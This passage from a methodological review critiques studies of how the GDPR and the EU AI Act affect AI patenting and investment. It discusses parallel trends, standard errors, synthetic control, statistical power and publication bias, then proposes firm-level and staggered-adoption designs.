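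Studies of how EU regulation affects innovation reach different conclusions. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) concludes that the GDPR led to fewer AI patents, while *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) concludes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act suppressed innovation. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorted AI patents by how much data the technology needs, and found that firms selling in the EU moved towards methods that need less and that total AI patenting in the EU seems to have fallen. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein), a review of this literature, puts that fall at 1.1%. Two student theses, *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation* (Desmet, 2025) and *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025),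 found mostly insignificant effects.

| Study | Countries and years | Rule and start date | Outcome | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 48, 2000–2019 | GDPR, 2011 | AI patents in the US | Countries with weaker privacy laws | About 10% fewer |
| Frey and colleagues | 57, 2010–2021 | GDPR, about 2018 | AI patents by need for data | Applicants less exposed to the EU | Shift to data-saving AI, EU total down 1.1% |
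| Tomić and Dragičević | EU and 11 others, to 2021 | AI Act, 2021 | AI patents in Europe | US, or a mix of countries | EU ahead of the US, not significant |
| Desmet | 35, 2014–2020 | GDPR, 2018 | Patents, papers, investment | Nine countries outside the EU | Mostly not significant |
| Rydfors | 5, 2011–2021 | GDPR | AI patents | Canada and Israel | Not significant |

### Would Europe have kept pace anyway?

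Yoon and colleagues and Rydfors use *difference-in-differences*, the standard method in this literature. The researcher takes the change in the affected countries and subtracts the change in the unaffected ones:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (others after − others before)

Permanent differences between the groups cancel out, and so do events that affect both equally, such as a worldwide boom in AI patents. The remaining difference is the effect of the rule only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. Researchers can't check it for the years after the rule, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand.

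A long-standing difference between America and Europe can produce a new gap between them if its influence grows. America's venture capital market was deeper than Europe's long before 2018, but that depth probably mattered more once AI start-ups needed large sums. Martin and von Grafenstein therefore go too far when they write that anything already affecting Europe before the GDPR can "by definition" be ruled out as an explanation of later changes.

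In a before-and-after comparison, steady growth can look like the effect of a policy. Tomić and Dragičević compare AI patent applications at the European Patent Office in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with the yearly average for 2016–2020. Applications rose by 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević interpret the EU's 19-point lead as a sign that regulation and industrial policy together directed innovation into AI. But steady annual growth of 28% in the EU and 23% in the United States since 2016, with no change in 2021, would produce rises of 97.5% and 78.4% in the same comparison.

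Tomić and Dragičević tested false start dates and found an AI Act "effect" before the Commission had proposed the Act. They attribute this to anticipation, because the Commission had published an AI strategy in 2018 and a white paper in 2020. That is possible, but a lead that had nothing to do with policy would produce the same result.

To support the anticipation story, they counted EU policy documents on AI and found that the running total tracks AI patents better than the date of the proposal does. But a running total can only rise, and AI patents also rose over most of the period, so cumulative sales of graphics chips might have fitted just as well. The Commission may also have written more about AI because companies were inventing more of it.

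They do account for earlier trends in spending on research and development (R&D). Around the time of the AI Act proposal, R&D as a share of GDP rose by 4.4% in the EU and 10.5% in the United States. They don't attribute the difference to regulation, because the gap had been widening gradually since 2005. This reasoning is fair, but the same caution should apply to the EU's lead in AI patents.

Yoon and colleagues face the opposite problem, because the gap they found may have opened for reasons other than the GDPR. They start the treatment period in 2011, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, called for comprehensive reform of privacy rules. They argue that inventors began to adapt when the reform was announced. They also found a negative effect when they moved the date to 2016 or 2018, but a gap that widened steadily after 2011 would produce a negative estimate at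 all three dates.

The AI boom could have caused such a gap, since Desmet notes that the United States began the push towards AI in 2012 and other countries followed. Yoon and colleagues report that their result holds without the countries that file the most patents, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. But the gap could still have arisen because the boom reached Europe later than other regions.

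Their check for parallel trends compares the gap between the groups in each year from 2003 to 2010 with the gap in the year before. None of these changes was significant, but small changes can add up. If EU countries had fallen behind by 1.5% a year, the change in any single year might not have been significant, but the total over eight years would have been more than 11%, about as large as the effect attributed to the GDPR.

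### Which countries count as unaffected

Yoon and colleagues excluded Argentina, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland because the French data protection authority rated their privacy laws as equivalent to the GDPR. Tomić and Dragičević use four of those six as comparison countries, and Israel is one of only two comparison countries in Rydfors.

Neither including nor excluding countries that had a strict law throughout is obviously wrong. Difference-in-differences compares changes, so these countries are valid comparisons as long as their laws didn't change at the same time. Excluding them also removes some of the rich, inventive economies that most resemble western Europe.

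The United Kingdom and Norway are harder to defend as unaffected countries in a study of the GDPR. The UK applied the GDPR from 2018 and kept its rules after leaving the EU, and Norway adopted it through the European Economic Area. Tomić and Dragičević include both in their comparison group, and Desmet includes Norway. Tomić and Dragičević also report that AI patents grew by 51% in the UK and 87% in the EU, and they count this against the view that regulation stifles innovation. This difference can't be evidence about the GDPR, because the GDPR applied in both the UK and the EU.

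The choice of patent office can also change the result. Yoon and colleagues count patents in the United States, while Tomić and Dragičević count applications in Europe. If a German company stopped filing in the United States but kept filing in Europe, only Yoon and colleagues would record a decline.

### 960 observations from 48 countries

Yoon and colleagues' main estimate is a coefficient of −0.108, which they report as 10.8% fewer AI patents a year. Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation* repeats that figure as a warning to policymakers. The model works with the logarithm of patents, so the percentage should come from this formula:

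percentage change = 100 × (e^*b* − 1)

For *b* = −0.108 the answer is −10.2%, so the difference hardly matters, but it does matter for larger coefficients. Yoon and colleagues write that EU countries with low "indulgence", one of the six cultural traits in Hofstede's model, produced about 103% fewer patents, which is impossible. Their coefficient of −1.029 corresponds to 64% fewer patents.

The estimate's precision is the greater worry. The results table gives p-values but no standard errors. For the main effect, *p* rounds to 0.000, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 or less, and that would be remarkably precise for a comparison of 48 countries.

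The model may be counting patents as evidence when it should be counting countries. Yoon and colleagues use Poisson regression, a method for counts. In its basic form, it treats each patent as a separate random event. With *a* and *b* patents in the EU before and after the rule, and *c* and *d* elsewhere, the standard error is then roughly

√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

With 20,000 patents in the EU and 200,000 elsewhere in each period, this gives 0.01. The result would be the same even if all the patents came from just two countries, one inside the EU and one outside.

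A tax credit or subsidy can raise a country's patents for a decade, so twenty years of data from Germany contain much less information than twenty unrelated observations. Researchers deal with this by *clustering* standard errors by country, which allows errors within a country to be related. Desmet does this, but Yoon and colleagues don't mention it in their article.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Reduce each country to one number, the change in its (logged) patents from before 2011 to after, and compare the average for 24 EU countries with the average for 24 others. Suppose that within each group these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical country might grow 65% more or 39% less than its group. The standard error is then

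0.5 × √(1/24 + 1/24) = 0.14

and the 95% confidence interval around Yoon and colleagues' estimate runs from a 33% fall to a 20% rise. The estimate would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 0.19. Their control variables remove some of the variation between countries, so the true interval may be narrower than this. But it would have to be much narrower to exclude zero, even before allowing for the fact that all the EU countries share one law.

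Standard errors that are too small would also help explain why Yoon and colleagues found support for all six of their hypotheses about culture. They hypothesized that the GDPR did less harm in countries with more individualism, masculinity and indulgence, and more harm in countries with more uncertainty avoidance, acceptance of unequal power and long-term orientation.

The six results are not independent confirmations. Individualism and acceptance of unequal power are correlated at −0.69 across the sample, and Yoon and colleagues cite research that reduces the six traits to three. Individualism is also correlated at 0.63 with being a developed country, so its apparent protection may come from wealth. Yoon and colleagues also give managers and governments confusing advice, naming Portugal first as an example of low uncertainty avoidance and later as an example of high uncertainty avoidance.

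Tomić and Dragičević handle clustering better. Their regression has 627 observations from 33 countries over 19 years. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so they use a *wild cluster bootstrap*. They generate thousands of artificial data sets by reversing the sign of all the errors for randomly chosen countries, then compare the real result with the spread of results from those data sets. They estimate that regulation explains 1.7% of the gap in R&D spending between the EU and the United States, with a confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%.

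However, the regression measures regulation by an OECD index of product market rules, which covers matters such as state ownership and barriers to new firms, and it includes neither the GDPR nor the AI Act. The OECD updates the index only every five years, so the 19 years of data include about four real measurements per country. The outcome is total R&D spending in all fields, from drugs to cars. Public R&D spending is one of the explanatory variables and also part of that total, so some of its 34% share of the gap is true by definition. The shares of the six factors add up to 155%, so something the table doesn't list must offset the extra 55%.

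Tomić and Dragičević say that their causal conclusions rest on this regression and on synthetic control. The regression does not address the AI Act, so their causal conclusions about the Act depend on synthetic control alone.

### Building a synthetic Europe

When no single country matches the EU well, a researcher can combine several. The *synthetic control* method weights unaffected countries so that their average follows the EU as closely as possible before the rule. The estimated effect is the difference between the EU and this "synthetic EU" after the rule. For AI patents, Tomić and Dragičević's synthetic EU is 50% United States, 22% United Kingdom, 19% South Korea and 10% Switzerland (rounded).

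To see whether the effect could be due to chance, the researcher pretends that each comparison country in turn had adopted the rule and estimates a *placebo* effect for it. Tomić and Dragičević have 11 comparison countries, so the EU's effect is ranked among 12, and its p-value is its rank divided by 12. They also tested the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme.

| Rule | Share of patents studied | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Typical error before the rule | Rank | p-value |
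|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Security and cryptography | −4.6 | 0.030 | 3 of 12 | 0.25 |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | +12.4 | 0.122 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| AI Act | Core AI | +3.8 | 0.050 | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |

None of the three effects stands out from the placebos, and none could have passed the usual 5% test. Even if the EU's effect had been the largest of all, its p-value would have been 1/12, or 0.083. A researcher needs at least 19 comparison countries for the smallest possible p-value to reach 0.05.

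The AI Act estimate has further problems. If the errors in the table are shares between 0 and 1, as the labels suggest, the synthetic EU typically missed the real one by 5 percentage points before 2021, which is more than the estimated effect of 3.8 points. The only year counted as after the Act is 2021, and part of that year came before the Commission proposed it in April. The Act became law only in 2024, so at most the estimate measures how inventors reacted to a draft.

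Tomić and Dragičević concede that one later year "prevents stronger claims" and say they don't rely on synthetic control alone. Yet in their discussion they list synthetic control among the methods that "all return the same verdict". Its estimate for the GDPR, a loss of 4.6 points, doesn't support that verdict.

Desmet's thesis has the same limitation. She compares the EU with nine countries, so the lowest p-value the ranking method can give is 0.10. Yet she describes several effects as highly significant. Her formula probably counts only placebo effects larger than the EU's, so the p-value can be zero.

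Her estimates also change with the method. For patents in the main AI category, the panel regression gives a negative coefficient and synthetic control gives a positive effect of 1.3 patents per million people, though neither is significant. For data-processing patents, synthetic control shows a gain of 0.8 per million for the EU as a whole. When she splits the EU into more and less innovative countries and builds a synthetic version of each group, both groups show a loss. The effect can't be positive for the whole EU and negative for both groups, so at least one of the synthetic versions must be a poor estimate of the counterfactual.

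Desmet included agriculture and construction because she expected the GDPR to have little effect on them. Yet some of the significant losses she found were in AI investment in agriculture and R&D in construction. Tomić and Dragičević had a milder version of this problem when they tested whether the GDPR appeared to affect green patents and got a t-statistic of 2.29, which is normally significant. These results suggest that the EU was diverging from other economies for reasons unrelated to privacy law.

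### Why finding no effect doesn't show there is none

As with small QCA studies, an insignificant result may only mean that the study had little power. To show that a rule did little harm, a researcher needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any harm that would matter.

The country panels are unlikely to give a clear answer, because they include too few countries to detect small effects. Even if growth had a standard deviation of only 0.2 within each group, the fall would have to be about 15% for a comparison of 24 EU countries with 24 others to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect the 1.1% fall that Martin and von Grafenstein report from Frey and colleagues' work, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.014. Rydfors had only five countries, three of them in the EU. There are ten ways to choose three countries from five, so a permutation test could not give a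 p-value below 10%, however strong the effect. His finding that the GDPR caused no significant shift to data-saving AI therefore doesn't contradict Frey and colleagues, who found increases of only 1.6% in data-saving patents and decreases of 1.5% in data-intensive ones.

Tomić and Dragičević use a different standard, stressing that innovation did not decline in absolute terms after any of the three rules. They say this alone refutes the strongest version of the claim that regulation kills innovation. It does refute the claim that regulation stops innovation altogether, but AI patents were booming everywhere. If EU applications would have risen by 120% without the proposed Act and rose by 98% with it, the proposal reduced them by a tenth even though they grew rapidly. The EU's growth also looks less impressive beside that of the rest of the world, where applications rose slightly more, by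 102%.

Martin and von Grafenstein note that in medical research, a lack of quantitative evidence is hardly evidence of absence, a point that also applies more generally. They argue that it would be surprising if the GDPR were not obstructing such research, given the many complaints from researchers and the evidence from other fields. Their expectation is reasonable, but it does not replace the missing quantitative evidence.

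Much of their evidence on AI comes from surveys of German firms. In a 2024 survey by the industry association Bitkom, 52% of respondents said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% in the two previous years. In a 2024 survey by the research institute ZEW, 24% said it hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. These answers are good evidence that many managers see the GDPR as an obstacle. They can't show how much AI the firms would have used without the GDPR, and the gap between 52% and 24% suggests that the result depends a great deal on whom the surveyors ask and how.

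### Different questions and fragile estimates

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Tomić and Dragičević's GDPR results concern security and cryptography patents, while Yoon and colleagues count AI patents. Both could be right if the GDPR led firms to invent better ways of protecting data but made it harder to train AI on that data.

Tomić and Dragičević's results for security patents also depend on which patents are counted. EU patents grew by 23% and American ones by 47%, but high-quality patents grew by 71% in the EU and 44% in the US. They treat a patent as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. A team from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands would meet this test, but a team from California, Texas and New York would not, so growing cooperation within Europe could look like rising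 quality.

Frey and colleagues' main finding is about the direction of AI innovation rather than the amount, and a country could switch from data-intensive to data-saving methods without inventing less. Their design is more informative than a comparison of countries because it uses differences in how much applicants depend on EU markets. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) and the figures in Martin and von Grafenstein's review present Frey and colleagues' analysis, so all three sources count as one piece of evidence.

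Europeans may also get fewer AI products even if European inventors are as productive as ever. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) reports on a study of 375 large language models by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It found that 11% arrived late or never in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK, a difference of about 15 models. The researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Because the UK has nearly the same privacy law, the gap must come from something else, such as stricter enforcement in the EU, and the GDPR's full effect could be larger than the gap.

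Results for the GDPR also cannot substitute for results on the AI Act. Brookings' *regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* warns against generalising from the GDPR to all technology regulation. The GDPR covers personal data in every industry, while the AI Act places its heaviest duties on particular uses of AI.

This explanation can't account for the disagreement about how much the GDPR reduced AI patenting. Yoon and colleagues estimate a fall of 10%, Frey and colleagues estimate a fall of about 1%, and Desmet's estimate changes sign with the method. The three studies' outcomes are similar enough that their estimates should be closer together if they all measured the effect well.

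The 1% fall is more credible than the 10% fall because it comes from comparing applicants and doesn't depend on a starting date seven years before the law applied. The best current estimate is probably that the GDPR caused a small loss of AI patents and a modest shift towards data-saving methods, though it may have had no effect. The patent data stop before the AI Act existed, so they can't support either side of the argument about it.

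## Do publication incentives favour fragile findings?

Researchers who estimate the effect of the GDPR on AI innovation have to make several choices. They can keep countries with equivalent privacy laws in the sample or exclude them. The start date can be 2011, 2016 or 2018. The outcome can be American patents, European patents, publications or the number of AI companies, and the method can be difference-in-differences or synthetic control. Each option is defensible, and together they allow 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses. An article usually presents one of them as its main result.

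If the GDPR had no effect and the 48 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be 91%. The real chance would be lower because the analyses share much of their data, but still well above the 5% that readers of a single published result would assume.

### Selection without misconduct

A researcher can produce a fragile finding without running all 48 analyses and hiding 47. Suppose her first estimate looks odd, she notices that Switzerland has a privacy law like the GDPR, and she drops the country from her sample. The new estimate makes sense, so she stops. Dropping Switzerland was reasonable, but she wouldn't have looked for a reason to do it if the first estimate had been what she expected. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this a "garden of forking paths".

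In QCA, researchers' choices include the cases, conditions, calibration anchors and consistency threshold. COMPASSS's *Common Errors in QCA* (2024) recommends that researchers reconsider their calibration if every occupied row of the truth table leads to the outcome. This is sound advice, because such a table can't separate one combination from another. But someone who recalibrates after seeing the table can also see which anchors produce a neat formula.

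Journals that prefer clear results add a second round of selection. Suppose a study compares AI patents in 24 EU countries with those in 24 others, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.14. The estimate would be significant only if it showed a fall of at least about a quarter or a rise of at least about a third. If the GDPR's true effect were a 1.1% reduction, about one such study in twenty would reach significance. That study would overstate the size of the effect more than twentyfold and have a roughly 40% chance of getting the direction wrong. A journal that accepted only significant results from such studies would never print an estimate close to the truth, even if every author were honest.

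### How often null results disappear

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, used the records of a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. This let them trace all 221 studies, including the unpublished ones, which are usually hard to count. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results. EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary for science editors, puts the publication rates at about 60% and 20%. Differences in quality are unlikely to explain much of this gap, because every proposal had passed rigorous peer review. At these rates, if half of all studies found strong results, the published literature would contain three strong results for every null one.

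In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

Unpublished null results probably can't explain that whole gap. If positive results were three times as likely to be published as null results, as in the survey experiments, a true rate of 44% would appear as 70%, not 96%. Flexible analysis may account for some of the rest. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, in which case the comparison overstates the problem in ordinary articles.

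Pressure to publish a lot doesn't seem to raise the share of positive results. In *Does Scientific Productivity Increase the Publication of Positive Results?*, Schiekiera reports on 2,280 studies by 99 German research groups in clinical psychology. About 90% of the results were positive, with no significant difference between groups that published a lot and those that published little. But all the groups depend on similar journals, so the comparison can't show how much the journals' preferences affect that share.

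Selection also doesn't mean that most published findings are false. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* points out that many replications can fail even when most of the original studies found true effects. If a typical study has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect, 60% of exact replications will miss it.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Most of this evidence comes from experiments. Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) examined work more like AI policy research in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care.

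The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, the direction the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams submitted 89 conclusions, as some submitted two. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

Breznau and colleagues promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so the teams had no reason to look for a striking result. The teams also had to submit their plans before running their models. So researchers can disagree this much before any journal chooses what to publish, and a journal that favoured significant results could have published articles on either side from this one data set.

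The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained little of their disagreement. Breznau and colleagues tested 107 features of the teams and their models, but 95.2% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. The variation must still come from the teams' decisions. There were probably too many small decisions, combined in too many ways, for a reader to predict a model's result from its description.

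Attitudes to welfare are harder to measure than patents, so studies of patents may vary less. Studies of "AI readiness" or "decentralised governance" could easily vary as much as studies of welfare attitudes.

### Audits of QCA studies

Four reviews check how well published QCA studies document their choices. In *A Reproduction Analysis of 106 Articles Using Qualitative Comparative Analysis, 2016–2018*, Rohlfing, Königshofen and colleagues tried to reproduce every reported result. In *QCA in International Relations*, Ide and Mello (2022) compared studies with recommended practice, as did Thomann and two co-authors in another review. *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) to address causality in complex systems* covers public health.

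| Review | Studies | Data | Thresholds and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohlfing and colleagues | 106 in the social sciences | None available for 20 | Not judged |
| Ide and Mello | 43 in international relations | No data or truth table in 3 | 44% mention a robustness test |
| Thomann | 86 in public administration | Not singled out here | Few justify their consistency thresholds |
| Public health review | 26 | Raw data in 10 | 15 discuss calibration adequately |

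Rohlfing and colleagues fully reproduced only 28 of the 106 articles, and only five of those without guesswork or help from the authors. But one wrong number in an appendix counted as a failure, and many of the other 78 articles failed on only a few items, so the low figure doesn't mean that most of the conclusions were wrong.

None of these reviews covers AI governance. Khanal and colleagues' study of Chinese provinces and Sun and Chen's study of eight countries both printed their data, which many of the audited articles did not. Both studies contained errors that readers could find only because the data were printed, so studies that withhold their data may well contain similar errors.

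Rohlfing and Schwalbach, in *Publication Bias in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, found that every solution in the QCA studies they reviewed from 2015 to 2017 reached the conventional consistency threshold of 0.75. Researchers normally exclude truth-table rows below the threshold before they derive a solution, which weakens this finding as evidence of bias. A null result in QCA is usually an analysis that yields no solution. Fatima and colleagues published a null result about research in national AI plans, alongside positive findings. Rohlfing and Schwalbach also used simulations to show that a researcher who wants a positive result can always produce one.

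The software may narrow the published results further. In *Small Act, Huge Effect*, Thiem and Haesebrouck replicated 160 QCA studies and identified algorithms as a separate source of publication bias. Rohlfing and colleagues note that rerunning a study can yield more formulas than its authors reported.

### The GDPR finding from article to advocacy

Yoon and colleagues' estimate that the GDPR reduced AI patents by about 10% soon appeared outside the academic literature. Luis Alfonso Dau, one of the researchers, discussed it in Northeastern University's *AI innovation drops under EU data regulations, researcher says*. The Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, then used it to argue against strict rules.

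| | Journal article | University press release | Business group's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the "after" period | 2011 | Mentions only 2018 | Mentions only 2018 |
| Countries with equivalent laws | Left out of the main analysis | Included in the conclusion | Not mentioned |
| Earlier research | Mixed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Size of the effect | 10.8% fewer patents, relative to the earlier gap | No figure | 10.8%, later a decrease of "more than 10 percent" |
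| Benefits for consumers | Part of a trade-off | Possibly "critical" | New rights over personal data |

The missing start date matters most. Seven of the nine years that the researchers counted as "after" came before the law applied, so a reader who sees only 2018 will wrongly assume that they compared innovation before and after it took effect.

Northeastern University extends the finding to countries with "similar regulations", although Yoon and colleagues had excluded six such countries, but it keeps Dau's statement that the researchers aren't calling the GDPR detrimental. The Bay Area Council omits that statement. It refers to "universal findings", although the estimated effect varied with national culture, and to a "seven-year period", although the data end in 2019. It also describes a relative shortfall in patents as a decrease, but patents can grow and still fall short.

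Neither the press release nor the article's abstract contains the 10.8% figure, so Bay Area Council probably took it from the full article, which also states the qualifications. The main reason to doubt the estimate is that it looks far too precise for a sample of 48 countries. Yoon and colleagues don't list this among their qualifications, so even a faithful summary would have left it out.

### Demand for quick lessons

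Governments are writing AI laws now and can't wait ten years for better data, so the studies available when a parliament debates a new law are the first studies of earlier ones. These cover few countries and short periods, so their estimates are noisy, and the statistically significant ones are likely to be exaggerated.

Rankings meet the same demand because they provide a headline about every country each year. Newspapers had already reported the Oxford index's 2025 ranks when Oxford Insights replaced the incorrect scores. It is hard to measure how far this demand changes what researchers write, but an official who needs a recommendation within days has little use for an inconclusive finding.

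Some null results on the GDPR are in places where officials seldom look. Rydfors's is in Lund University's collection of student papers, and Desmet's is also in a thesis. This fits publication bias, but small samples may more simply explain why such work doesn't reach a journal. Null results can attract attention when they answer a public claim, as Tomić and Dragičević's do.

Supporters of privacy rules can also quote a study. *Privacy trade-offs in international markets* (Chisam, Moffett and colleagues, 2026), published in the same journal as Yoon and colleagues' study, found across 24 countries that privacy regulation often strains companies' finances at first and improves their performance later. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding, which concerns patents rather than company performance, but an advocate who quotes only one of the two gives a misleading picture.

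### Exploratory research and preregistration

With *preregistration*, researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. Jacobs (2019) explains that it works the same way as results-blind review, in which reviewers judge a manuscript that omits its findings. In both, people make their choices without knowing which would produce a strong result.

Case researchers can object that they learn what to look for as they go. Khanal and colleagues noticed the role of enthusiastic provincial leaders only when they returned to Guangxi, and no plan written beforehand would have included it. Such exploratory work is legitimate if researchers label it exploratory, because readers then know the explanation still needs testing on other cases.

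It is less clear how many QCA studies can use this defence. Rohlfing and Schwalbach found that most published studies were confirmatory and that researchers rarely moved back and forth between ideas and cases. Thomann and her co-authors classed 53% of public administration studies as exploratory and fewer than a third as tests of theory. The two reviews cover different fields and may distinguish exploratory from confirmatory studies differently. But Thomann's team also found that almost all the studies presented their formulas as causal relationships, which an exploratory study can't justify.

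Researchers can preregister some parts of an iterative study and leave others open. They could fix the anchors and thresholds in advance, then log any changes with dates and reasons. Rohlfing and Schwalbach have written a preregistration protocol for QCA. Even with such a protocol, a researcher may have seen the pattern before she registers her plan, because most country data are already public.

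### Registered reports, shared files and full reporting

Results-blind review helps even when the authors have seen the data, because it stops editors and reviewers from choosing papers by their findings. In 2015, *Comparative Political Studies* invited manuscripts without results. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that 19 submissions led to three published papers. A pilot of this size can show that the procedure is workable, but not how much bias it removes. Authors can still choose which analysis to submit, unless they register it before running it.

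Sharing files takes little effort when a study has 30 countries and five conditions. Of the 29 articles in Rohlfing and colleagues' audit that used R or Stata, only eight came with the script. Most of the other audited articles used point-and-click software that leaves no script to share, so the researchers would need to write down each anchor and threshold. The COMPASSS checklist also covers how researchers handled missing data and which conditions they used only in robustness tests. Shared files help readers find errors, but they don't show which analyses a researcher tried and discarded.

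To deal with discarded analyses, researchers can report every reasonable specification. Someone studying the GDPR could publish all 48 estimates in one chart, mark the one she prefers and explain why. Readers would then see whether a 10% fall is typical or extreme. The average of the 48 would not necessarily be the best estimate, because some choices are better than others and she could shift the average by adding near-duplicates. Breznau and colleagues add that a list based on one team's approach may miss choices that other teams would make, so the chart would probably understate how much researchers could disagree.

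## What designs would give stronger evidence?

Even a chart of all 48 estimates of the GDPR's effect couldn't show what would have happened without the law. To estimate that, researchers need to compare cases where the rule differs but little else does. Such cases are easier to find among firms, states or websites than among countries.

### Comparing firms by their exposure to a rule

A stronger design compares firms in the same country that a law affects to different degrees. The GDPR, for example, greatly affects an Indian software company that sells half its services in Europe but hardly affects a competitor that sells only in India. Both face the same Indian taxes and interest rates, so a researcher can compare how their profits changed after 2018 and repeat the comparison in other countries. Brookings reports on a study of this kind covering 61 countries. At firms heavily exposed to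 EU markets, profits fell by 8% on average and sales by 2%. Small technology firms did worse than average, while big IT service providers had no significant decline.

The researcher needs data on each firm's sales by destination from before the rule, because firms may leave Europe to escape it. Several levels of exposure are better than two. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) sorts firms into five groups by their exposure to generative AI and compares each group with the least exposed firms in the same industry and year. If a regulation has an effect, the gaps should open when the rule starts and be widest for the most exposed firms.

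The same approach works for investment deals. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that after the GDPR, US investors led or solely financed investments in EU ventures less often. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows US investors' monthly deals with EU ventures falling from around 80 to 50, while their deals with US ventures rose from 200 to about 350. Comparing the two trends rules out causes that affected US investors everywhere, but not a boom confined to the US.

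Exposure comparisons measure a gap between firms, which can differ from the total effect. If exposed firms lose 4% of their sales to rivals of the same size, the gap is 8 percentage points even though total sales haven't changed. The gap can also understate the effect. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) points out that privacy laws are local while the web is global, so a company may apply European rules to all its users. Brookings warns that researchers mostly observe the start-ups that survived, so they miss the losses of any that a rule drove out of business.

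### What 30 countries and 600 firms can detect

Suppose a researcher measures the change in (logged) AI investment after a new rule. National events, such as a recession, move all firms in a country together, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each firm also has its own good or bad luck, with a standard deviation of 0.5. She wants an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level. The smallest effect she can detect is then roughly

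2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of units with and without the rule.

| Design | Calculation | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 national totals, 15 with the rule | 2.8 × 0.2 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.20 | 18% |
| 600 firms, 20 per country, half of them exposed in each country | 2.8 × 0.5 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.11 | 11% |
| 600 firms, 20 per country, all of them exposed in 15 countries | 2.8 × 0.229 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.23 | 21% |

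In the second design, every country has both exposed and unexposed firms, so national events cancel out. National events don't cancel out in the third design, where the researcher still has only 30 separate countries to compare. Each country's result is an average of 20 firms, with a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.5²/20) = 0.229, so she learns slightly less from her 600 firms than she would from the national totals. To detect a 5% fall, she would need about 3,000 firms in the second design, or about 480 countries in the first.

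These figures depend on the assumed standard deviations. If random variation specific to each firm had a standard deviation of 1, the second design could not detect a fall smaller than 20% and would lose its advantage over the national totals.

Ion's (2025) thesis on whether regulation affects how businesses adopt AI compares France with the United Kingdom. With one country on each side, such a study can't separate the effect of European rules from anything else that changed in only one of the two countries, however many businesses it includes.

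### State laws that start at different times

American states share a federal government and a national market but pass AI laws at different times. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes a tracker that lists more than 160 of these laws and their effective dates. In a *staggered adoption* design, a researcher compares the change in an outcome in a state when its law takes effect with the change over the same months in states that don't have the law yet.

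A standard regression can go wrong here because its comparison group also includes states that already have the law. Suppose a law prevents 10 deceptive adverts in its first year and 20 in its second, and state A adopts it a year before state B. In the year B's law starts, adverts fall by 10 in B and by another 10 in A. Comparing the two states gives an estimated effect of zero, although the law works in both.

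Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated election content or require campaigns to label it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) applies detection software to the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office. Its abstract reports that candidates in states with such laws do not produce measurably less AI content than other candidates, but its introduction reports modestly less in federal races and no difference in state and municipal ones.

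This is weak evidence that the laws failed. Nearly all of them target only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, while the software screens for all AI-generated content. If 2% of that content were deceptive and a law eliminated all the deceptive content, the measured total would fall by only 2%. The thousands of candidates also share about fifty state legislatures, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of candidates.

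States also choose whether to legislate, and those that do may already have had more AI in their campaigns. The design works best when the timing of the laws depends on something unrelated to the outcome, such as the legislative calendar.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

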